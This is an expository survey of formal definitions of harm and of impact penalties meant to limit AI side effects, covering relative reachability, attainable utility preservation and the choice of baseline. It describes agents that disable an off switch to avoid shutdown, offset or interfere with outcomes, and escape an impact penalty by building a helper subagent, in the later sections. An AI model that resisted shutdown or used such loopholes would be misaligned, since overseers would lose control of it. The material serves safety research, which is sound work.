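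Some philosophers think harm has always meant this. In *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, Tahzib quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that one can harm people by denying them what is due to them, even if they end up no worse off. That fits the waiter's case well. But on this view, anyone who wants to measure harm must first know what people owe each other, so an engineer can't use a definition of harm to avoid disputes about duties.

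### The car that hits the fence

Failures to benefit and pre-emption can occur in the same accident. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car on a motorway that detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less seriously than he would have been if he had hit the stationary car.

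Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car. If the default action is to carry straight on, his utility under the default is 0, so the counterfactual harm of steering into the fence is zero and the benefit is 0.5.

Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at 1, because Bob may expect to arrive unhurt. His actual utility is lower, which satisfies H1. For H2, they hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary car. If it had not hit the fence either, Bob would have been unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. H3 fails, however, because driving straight on would in reality have injured him more. The car therefore harmed Bob without strictly harming him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

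Bob thinks he could have swerved round the stationary car if the system had alerted him. If he is right, an alert was a third option that would have left him unhurt, and the car strictly harmed him by comparison with that option. The harm under Richens and colleagues' formula would also change, to 0.5, if alerting the driver were the default action. Bob and the manufacturer disagree partly about his driving and partly about which options the designers should have given the car. A manufacturer can remove a harm from the calculation by leaving an option out of the model.

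An older example shows that whether an act is harmful can depend on the available alternatives. Veronica pulls Betty from a fast-moving river and breaks Betty's arm in the process. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, Veronica did not harm her. If Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm, the answer under Beckers and colleagues' definition depends on the default utility. Veronica harmed Betty if Betty could expect to come out uninjured, but not if the default for someone in Betty's position was to drown. Beckers and colleagues think the lower default is quite defensible.

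### Default action or default utility

Each group has found cases in which the other's default gives a bad answer. Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent that performs the default action never causes harm. For example, a doctor might follow the clinical guidelines and prescribe a standard drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm under this definition, even though the prescription led to the reaction.

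Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is only a baseline for comparison and carries no moral approval. Any action does zero harm compared with itself, so to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, they would compare it with no drug, which gives a positive harm. If a doctor wrongly fails to treat someone, they would compare that with the treatment the guidelines require. If a passer-by with no duty to the patient does nothing, the default is also doing nothing, so she causes no harm.

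This answers the allergy case, but the person asking must choose a suitable comparison each time. An accident investigator can do that afterwards, but an agent that weighs harms in advance needs a rule for picking its default, and Richens and colleagues do not offer a general one.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) take the objection further in *Quantifying Harm*, observing that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Minimising harm would then mean leaving every patient untreated rather than giving treatment 2, although half of them would die instead of a fifth. Richens and colleagues don't propose to minimise harm alone, and under their harm-penalised utility the outcome depends on λ. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so if these are the only choices, an agent with λ above 3 leaves the patients untreated. Richens and colleagues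 use values of 10 and 100 in a study of drug doses, so the objection applies to the degree of harm aversion that they consider suitable for medicine.

The default-utility account also has awkward cases, which Richens and colleagues describe in an appendix. In one, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer has a duty to rescue him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier dead.

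The sharpshooter clearly harmed the soldier, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead. H1 therefore holds for the officer too. H2 holds because, if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier survives. H3 also holds, since the soldier would have fared no worse with a rescue attempt. On this definition, then, the officer strictly harmed a man he could not have saved.

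Theft poses a different problem. Suppose Bob has one dollar, Alice steals K dollars from his credit card, and Eve then gives him the same amount. If Bob's default is the dollar he started with, he has not fallen below it, so H1 fails and Alice did not harm him under the definition. To count the theft as a harm of K dollars, Bob's default would have to be at least 1 + K dollars, which means it would have to rise with the amount Alice steals. One could instead judge Bob's position just after the theft, but then someone would have to choose when to judge it.

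The soldier example seems more damaging, because it doesn't depend on an odd choice of default. The problem arises because H2 allows facts to be held fixed that would have changed, which is also how it gives the right answer about the cannonball. Default actions also have a practical advantage over default utilities, because a tester can often run a default action and record what happens, which is impossible with a default utility. But injured people often want to say that every option the designers considered was inadequate, and a definition based on a default action cannot express that complaint.

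### How much harm, and to how many people

*Quantifying Harm* turns H1 and H2 into a number. If u is the person's actual utility, u′ the utility of the better outcome in H2, and d the default utility, the harm is

*max(0, min(d, u′) − u)*

and if several alternatives qualify, Beckers and colleagues take the largest value. The harm cannot exceed the person's shortfall from the default, or the shortfall from what the agent could have achieved. They give the example of a 100-dollar restaurant bill in a place where the usual tip is 20 dollars. A customer with only 5 dollars in cash does no harm by leaving all of it, because she cannot do better. If she leaves 1 dollar, the harm corresponds to 4 dollars, not 19. With 30 dollars in her purse, she avoids harm by leaving 20, although the waiter would prefer all 30.

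When Beckers and colleagues apply this to the two treatments, they find that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. In the table, treatment 1 harms the 16 patients who die but would have lived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those who would have died of the disease, because it kills them before the disease could. Beckers and colleagues set the default at recovery, which they consider reasonable when such effective treatments exist.

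Richens and colleagues object that this makes treatment 1 harmful even though it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. Doctors would normally say that treatment 1 is less effective for those 16 patients, and drug trials likewise report side effects by comparison with a placebo. But a doctor who knew that a patient was one of the 16 and gave her treatment 1 anyway would deserve serious blame. Counting 16 harms makes most sense for an agent that could have known which patients they were.

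A suitable default can also protect someone from a gamble. Beckers and colleagues compare a drug that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) with an operation that either cures him completely (utility 1) or, with a small probability p, kills him (utility 0). If he regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, his default is 1. The drug then causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of p, so the operation is less harmful. If he has got used to life on the drug, his default is 0.5. The drug then causes no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.5p, so the drug is less harmful. Maximising expected utility would mean choosing the operation in both cases.

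Beckers and colleagues' treatment of small risks is less convincing as a basis for safety. They consider a driverless car that has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. People still prefer the faster car, even when they know the figures. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues multiply each harm by a weight that can differ from its probability, and they let a tiny probability have zero weight. But over a billion trips, the faster setting would kill about 500 more people. A definition that gives each of those risks zero weight would describe drivers' habits accurately but be a poor guide for a regulator. Beckers and colleagues leave it to policymakers to weigh how people react to such risks against how they should react.

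Adding up harms raises the question of defaults again. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five dying patients. Maximising total utility favours killing him. They suggest taking everyone's current state of health as the default, so that killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This seems to work only if the patients' default is the death they already face. If their default is being alive, even seriously ill, then each patient who dies ends up below it and would have lived if the hospital had killed Billy, so H1 and H2 hold for all five. The right answer about Billy therefore comes from deciding that the patients have no claim on his organs, and the choice of default only reflects that decision.

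They also worry about harms that fall on a few people. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if all of them belong to one poor minority than if they are a random sample. They propose listing in advance the groups that need protection, and adding a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to one of these groups exceeds the general average by some set amount. Richens and colleagues add up individual harms without any such penalty.

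### The dispute in medicine

Researchers also disagree about whether doctors should use counterfactual harm at all. An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers and colleagues, describes two positions. The statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating a patient if treatment raises the average chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients who would die with the treatment and recover without it. Beckers and colleagues show that their proposal amounts to a simpler version of Richens and colleagues' rule, with the same λ and no treatment as the default. Treatment 2 therefore passes Dawid and Senn's test but fails Mueller and Pearl's if λ is 3 or more.

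Those who give extra weight to harm appeal to the maxim "first, do no harm". *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) disputes that reading of the maxim. If the maxim asks doctors to provide the due standard of care, a doctor obeys it by taking proper account of the features of the patient that doctors are supposed to consider. Counterfactual harm depends on an outcome that nobody can observe, and a careful doctor may cause it without fault, so it cannot be the harm that the maxim forbids.

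*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) compares counterfactual harm with "interventionist harm", which concerns a treatment's utility across a population and ignores what would otherwise have happened to each patient. Researchers can estimate interventionist harm without knowing how each patient's outcome under one treatment relates to her outcome under another. Without that knowledge, the recovery rates for each treatment usually give only upper and lower limits on counterfactual harm. A trial of the two treatments would show that 50 per cent of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with either treatment. From those figures alone, the share of patients who die because of treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent for either one, so the trial cannot distinguish the harmless treatment from the one that kills 10 per cent of patients, who would have lived untreated.

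This is a serious drawback, but interventionist harm avoids it by treating the difference as irrelevant. The gap between the two definitions narrows as doctors learn more. If somebody develops a test for the allergy, a trial in allergic patients will show that treatment 2 kills all of them, and both definitions will then count against giving it to them.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts the formula for AI. It defines a "counterfactual harm gap", which is the harm of a decision relative to a default decision, as calculated in the AI's internal model. The gap therefore measures how much harm the AI expects to do, which may differ from the harm it actually does. The paper proves that an AI's behaviour places limits on this expectation, so an observer can estimate it roughly from data.

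*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the fixed default. When one of two actions does better on average, it defines that action's harm rate as the share of people who would have done better with the other. An action with a good average can still harm many people in this sense if its effects vary a lot from person to person. Treatment 2 compared with no treatment has a harm rate of 10 per cent, the same as before, but the definition doesn't single out no treatment as the comparison that matters. If the two treatments are compared directly, 16 patients in a hundred do worse with treatment 1 and another 16 do worse with treatment 2. The treatments tie on average, so the definition doesn't strictly cover this case, but the equal counts show that the reason for preferring treatment 1 depends on having a fixed default.

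### Whether to abandon the concept

Bradley drew a more drastic conclusion from the golf club and cannonball examples. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" (quoted by Beckers and colleagues) and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. He thought the counterfactual comparative account was the most plausible one available but still fatally flawed. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, agrees that omission and pre-emption are both real problems for the account, and traces them to a single cause.

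Others have tried to defend or revise the counterfactual comparative account. Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections, including that the account makes it hard to see how one could harm somebody while benefiting her. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, thinks the mistake is to judge every act by the same criterion, and would give priority to the alternatives relevant to the choice a situation presents. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, doubts that such revisions are enough, and argues that the account conflicts with the importance harm is supposed to have for what we ought to do.

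Another response is to change the baseline. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a version of the view that an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off, relative to a baseline drawn from her past. The philosopher Daniel Immerman proposed comparing an action with the agent's doing nothing, a baseline that designers of agents also often choose. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* rejects his proposal because it fails when an agent does several things at once. A robot might steady a ladder with one arm while it knocks over a vase with the other. If it had done nothing, the owner would have fallen off the ladder, so by this comparison breaking her vase did her no harm. The same problem would arise constantly for an agent that controls many devices at once.

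Beckers and colleagues think that formal causal models answer Bradley, because they force people to state the assumptions that verbal examples leave out. The models do make the disagreements precise, but the drowning soldier example shows that the disagreements remain. Bradley's proposal would change less than it seems to for someone testing an agent. The statement "Ten patients in a hundred die of this treatment who would have lived without it" specifies who is affected, what they lose and what the outcome is compared with, and a hospital can act on it whether or not anyone calls the deaths harm.

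## Defining side effects

A list of things to protect, such as Weld and Etzioni's, has to grow as agents become more capable. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) therefore proposes limiting how much an AI changes the world in any respect. An AI told to make paperclips would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things as they were. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls this the "do nothing else" part of the problem.

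An agent that avoids changing things also leaves bad things as they are, so the proposal needs justification. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that people have generally already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for knowing what they want. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, argue instead that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals is more likely to be able to pursue the right one once somebody specifies it. For example, designers can correct a mistake in the reward that sends a factory robot to the wrong place, but the correction comes too late if the robot has wrecked expensive equipment on the way.

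### A baseline and a deviation measure

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step. In state sₜ the agent takes action aₜ, earns the task reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and arrives in state sₜ₊₁. Write s′ₜ₊₁ for the baseline state at that moment and d for the deviation measure. The agent then receives

*r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)*

where β is the penalty weight. Nothing in the formula checks whether the task required the change. Breaking an egg may deviate from the baseline as much as breaking a vase does, but an omelette earns a large reward that outweighs the penalty, while saving a few seconds earns a small one that doesn't. If a designer sets the reward for speed too high, the robot will break the vase as readily as a cook breaks eggs.

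Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the run began;
- inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start; and
- stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

In a room where only the robot moves, the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. If a cat knocks the vase over after a minute, the inaction baseline contains a broken vase from then on, while the starting state still contains a whole one. If the robot breaks the vase in a room without the cat, the stepwise baseline contains a broken vase from the next step onwards, so the robot receives the penalty only once, rather than at every step as it would under the other two baselines.

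### Counting the states an agent can still reach

A broken vase matters partly because nobody can put it back together. Krakovna and colleagues express this idea with reachability. For any two states x and y,

*R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]*

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. The discount γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make longer journeys count for less. If the agent can never get from x to y, the reachability is 0. When γ = 1, R is called undiscounted reachability, and it is the agent's highest possible probability of getting from x to y, however long it takes.

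The unreachability measure is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), or how hard it is to get back to the baseline from the present state. Relative reachability instead asks how many other states have become harder to reach:

*d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, R(s′ₜ; x) − R(sₜ; x))*

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. Only losses count, as in the formula for counterfactual harm. The table applies undiscounted reachability to the delivery robot's room.

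| Can the robot still reach this state? | After doing nothing | After the short way | After the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| At start, vase intact | Yes | No | Yes |
| At goal, vase intact | Yes | No | Yes |
| At start, vase broken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At goal, vase broken | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Doing nothing leaves all 4 states reachable. The short way makes 2 of them unreachable, so its relative reachability penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The long way leaves all 4 reachable, so its penalty is 0. Suppose the short way earns a reward of 1, the long way earns 0.8, and the robot receives the penalty once, on arrival. The short way is then worth 1 − 0.5β and the long way 0.8, so the robot takes the long way when β is greater than 0.4. Under the unreachability measure, the short way has a penalty of 1, and the threshold falls to 0.2.

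Discounting makes even a harmless crossing count as a small deviation, because a robot on the far side needs time to get back. If the short way takes one step, the long way two, and γ is 0.9, relative reachability is about 0.45 for the short way and 0.07 for the long way. The robot now takes the long way when β is between about 0.52 and 11.4. Above that range, it doesn't deliver the parcel at all.

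Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability because unreachability doesn't measure how much damage the agent does. Once an agent has made the baseline unreachable, its penalty is the maximum of 1, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. But relative reachability only partly solves the problem. If the room contains several vases that the robot can break separately, each breakage halves the number of states it can still reach. The first vase adds 0.5 to the undiscounted penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001, so a robot that has broken nine vases has almost no reason to spare the tenth.

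The measure also gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. This would bring back some of the information about values that the approach was meant to avoid using. Computing their exact formula also requires the reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical in environments larger than a small grid.

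### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues measure change by its effect on what the agent could achieve. In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals that the agent doesn't pursue but must remain about equally able to pursue. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total discounted reward that the agent could expect under the ith function if it took action a in state s and then did its best by that function. Doing nothing is ∅. The penalty is

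*Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

and the agent's reward becomes

*R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)*

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. Scale(s) is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing. Dividing by it prevents the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result.

Suppose the delivery robot has two auxiliary goals, to finish the day with the vase intact and to finish it back at the start, each worth 1 without discounting. If the robot does nothing, both remain possible, so the scale is 2. Taking the short way rules out one of them, so the scaled penalty is 1/2, as before. But if both auxiliary goals concerned the robot's position, there would be no penalty for breaking the vase.

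In tests by Turner and colleagues, the designer did not need to choose the goals carefully, because random ones worked. Each goal was a reward function that gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 such functions, but as few as five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Their explanation is that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting some of them protects others that nobody specified. However, a random function in a small grid assigns a separate value to every possible position of the crate, while a random function of what a household robot's camera records might hardly depend on the vase. For settings that an agent can only partly observe, Turner and colleagues tentatively suggest a small set of goals related to the task.

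They also prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, converges with probability 1 with this penalty if there are finitely many states and actions and the usual conditions on exploration and learning rate hold. The theorem shows that the agent's estimates settle down, but it does not establish whether the resulting behaviour is safe.

Relative reachability and attainable utility are both what Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures. Each compares a set of values in the present state with the same values in the baseline and adds up the differences. Relative reachability uses one value for each state and normally counts only decreases, while attainable utility uses one for each auxiliary goal and counts changes in either direction. A designer can also combine these features differently.

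### Penalties that cause bad behaviour

A penalty can give an agent reasons to do things it otherwise would not do. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in simple grid worlds.

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so if the baseline is the starting state, the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. For the same reason, a delivery robot with this baseline would have an incentive to guard the vase against the cat, or to stop the owner from throwing the vase away.

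The inaction baseline removes that incentive but can create another. In the Vase world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour known as offsetting. Turner and colleagues designed the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It penalises the agent for the rescue only once, when the agent earns the reward, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

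The Box world tests whether a penalty depends on the amount of damage. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. Pushing it down into a corner gives a shorter route but leaves the box permanently stuck, while pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. The agent cannot return to the exact starting state after either push, because even when it can move the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty.

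Turner and colleagues introduced a fourth world, in which an off switch will end the run before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 runs on each combination and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. In the table, "losses" covers only decreases in value, and "all changes" also covers increases. They did not obtain results for the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world.

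| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability, discounted | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, discounted, losses | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
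| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Attainable utility, losses | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility, all changes | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Not tested |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not tested |

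With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passes the Sushi test only because the agent can never restore the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. With the inaction baseline, undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses passes the Vase test because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so there is no penalty for the agent to offset.

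An agent with no penalty scores 0.8 out of 1 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world, but 0 in the Box world. The first two worlds therefore mainly test whether a penalty makes a well-behaved agent worse, and only the Box result shows a penalty preventing damage to an object. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, for each combination and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. The passes show that some suitable weight exists, but a designer without the hidden measure would still have to find it.

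### Whether gaining power should count

It can be useful to penalise an agent for gaining ability to achieve things, as well as for losing it. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early post about attainable utility preservation, distinguishes actions that use up opportunities from actions that enlarge the set of outcomes an agent can bring about. Acquiring money or control over its surroundings enlarges that set, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from doing so.

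The difference between penalizing only losses and penalizing all changes is clearest with an off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can achieve far more than the baseline allows. A penalty on losses does not discourage this, because no auxiliary value has fallen. A penalty on all changes would be large, because avoiding shutdown affects the agent's ability to achieve almost any goal.

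Turner and colleagues checked this by changing their penalty one feature at a time in five small worlds, which tested whether the agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, return a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The full version, with the stepwise baseline and all changes counted, did well in all five. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, it blocked the pallet and disabled the switch.

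Relative reachability failed the switch and vase tests, but it used an inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their choices for both. If they are right, the baseline and the treatment of gains matter more than whether a method counts states or goals.

Krakovna and colleagues point out, however, that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalising losses alone does. For example, a robot that fitted a ramp at the front door would be penalised because the ramp would let it, and everyone else, do more than before.

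### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline also has a weakness. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it two steps later. Immediately after the action the vase is intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. The agent would therefore receive little or no penalty for the damage.

Turner and colleagues give a numerical example. An agent has two steps in which to disable an off switch, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch at once, its total discounted auxiliary reward is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the discount factor of 0.996 they use in their tests. The penalty for disabling the switch should be about that large, since the agent would otherwise be shut down. They calculate a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch on the next.

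A program can measure an action's side effects, including delayed ones, by comparing two imagined futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing for a while, and one in which it does nothing from the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues call these futures inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, at most nine steps ahead in their tests. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment and give distant ones less weight, so effects after the ninth step still count. Both methods need a model that predicts what will happen when the agent stops acting.

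Rollouts also penalise an agent for consequences that it was about to prevent. Lindner and colleagues take an example from later work by Krakovna, which used measures based on future tasks. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door behind it. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door does not cancel the penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to do so.

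In this case, people want the agent to undo an earlier action. Lindner and colleagues distinguish this case from the vase on the belt by the purpose of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shops, whereas rescuing the vase is the goal of the task. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, while the inaction baseline permits both.

Krakovna later proposed allowing all offsetting and continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and that some tasks are never finished. They would instead use a causal graph of the task and forbid the agent to interfere with anything that follows from reaching the goal. The graph would show that the vase's survival depends on the rescue, but that the open door does not depend on the shopping. Someone has to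 supply this graph, and they leave tasks without a definite goal as an open problem.

They also criticize the imagined futures. If an agent jumps, a rollout in which it then does nothing leaves out the landing, so the agent is penalized for a fall it would have avoided. They suggest using the agent's actual policy after the first action instead.

### Comparison with a world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a definition that would hold for an AI much more capable than its designers. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. They propose sending the start signal through a wire that runs through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the signal fails, so that this world has a real probability. The AI's utility is

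*U = u − μR*

where u is its ordinary goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the penalty weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that the AI cannot accept an enormous impact in return for an enormous gain.

To measure impact, they describe the world with a vast number of unrelated facts, perhaps billions. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for one complete set of values of these variables, X for the event that the AI came on, and ¬X for the event that it didn't. One version of the penalty is

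*R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|*

or the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any single set of values. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing at least some of the variables.

Comparing probabilities avoids penalizing the AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. The effect is large, but because nobody could have predicted it, the breakfast barely changes the probabilities.

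This formula can miss large changes. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up with any one of a million sets of values, and that the AI moves it to an entirely different million, also equally likely. No probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is tiny even though none of the original outcomes is still possible. Adding up the differences in probability would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one of several possibilities and say that softer versions might also work. Another of their proposals measures how much evidence an ideal observer would need, many years later, to tell whether the AI had ever been on.

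A stricter measure of impact makes it harder for the AI to do anything useful. Even the news that it had acted might influence economic policy or later research, so it could not act and still have a low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to exempt the effects that people want. Designers could leave the AI's message out of the impact calculation, which limits the danger to the message's contents. They could also split a task between two AIs, such as aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice calculates one coordinate and Bob the other, and each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses without the other coordinate, so each AI can give the right answer and still count as having a low impact. The scheme fails if the two can observe each other.

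### Escaping the penalty through a helper

A penalty on what an agent can do may not restrict what another agent does on its behalf. Armstrong raised this objection to both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation in 2020, with worked examples in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In one example, an agent earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button. It has one auxiliary reward, for a robot stepping on a red button, and is penalised whenever its own ability to earn that reward differs from the baseline.

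Under the stepwise baseline, the agent builds a helper and programs it to wait two turns and then pursue the agent's goal by any means. While the agent is building, its best way to earn the auxiliary reward is still to walk straight to the red button, so its ability to earn that reward doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. Afterwards the agent does nothing for ever. Doing nothing is also the baseline action, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

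Inaction rollouts block this version of the trick because, when the agent really is doing nothing, the helper cannot tell whether it is in the imagined future or the actual one. Once the helper exists, the penalty then behaves like one with an inaction baseline, and what the helper can do without increasing the penalty depends on which changes the penalty counts.

In one example, the agent is penalized for being closer to the red button than it was at the start, so it has to take a long detour to the blue one. It can avoid the penalty by staying at home and sending a helper straight past the red button, since its own distance from the button does not change. This works only if the agent cannot give the helper new orders, because otherwise it could order the helper onto the red button. If the agent is instead penalized for losing ability, it cannot cripple itself to equip an independent helper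 without incurring the penalty. It can still build an obedient helper, but it then keeps its ability to earn the auxiliary reward. Armstrong concludes that the objection damages attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability, because the first method tries to limit the agent's power, while the second tries to preserve an ability, which a helper does not undermine.

*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* describes how a helper could satisfy even a penalty that counts all changes. The helper gains the power to teleport, disables the agent, and promises to carry the agent to the red button after the right number of turns if asked. The agent never asks, but because it could, its measured ability doesn't change. One reader thought the helper was committed to keeping the agent's abilities in balance. Armstrong replied that the helper has the same goal as the agent, including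 the penalty, but the penalty applies only to the original agent's abilities, so the helper's are unrestricted.

Another reply to the shorter post called this the main open challenge in measuring impact. A reader of the longer post thought the penalty failed because it doesn't distinguish helpers from people, and asked who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. The answer depends on details such as the son's age, and the reader expected a reliable measure to need similar detail about its surroundings. Someone else argued that responsibility is irrelevant and that simple measures already work in complex environments. Turner and others had extended attainable utility preservation to larger worlds such as SafeLife, but their success there answers the objection only if the agents could have built helpers.

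Armstrong's general point is that an agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. The agent does not need to build a second robot to do this. For example, an agent that locks its legs so that it cannot turn may walk right past the red button without ever becoming able to step on it. Starting another program and giving up a permission are ordinary actions for a software agent, so a tester should include both among the agent's available actions.

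### Unsafe inaction and changes of unequal value

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues consider this a problem to solve before anyone uses such penalties for continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Because the baseline already includes the crash damage, spilling coffee over the seats adds little to it, and the agent isn't penalised for the spill. A baseline of following the road would work better, but it requires the designer to know the task.

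When small disturbances have large effects, doing nothing can become the only option with a low penalty. Every ordinary movement eventually changes the weather somewhere, so an agent that could predict these changes would be penalised for moving at all. Lindner and colleagues note that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. Making agents worse at prediction would not solve it, because they also need to predict well to avoid damage. Describing the world more coarsely helps a little, but even a coarse description would still include the specific weather. They recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, but in 2021 they knew of no working penalty of that kind.

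Penalising changes by their size can also lead an agent to choose a more harmful change because it is smaller. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty weight would shut the plant, while lowering it would risk more poison. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so. Auxiliary goals can express which changes matter, but the designer must then specify those goals correctly, which is the difficulty the penalty was meant to reduce.

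### Choosing the penalty weight

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the penalty weight, λ, as how much the designer doubts the reward. In their tests, a designer could apparently start with a high weight and lower it until the agent did something useful. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty was 1 and the agent's net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative.

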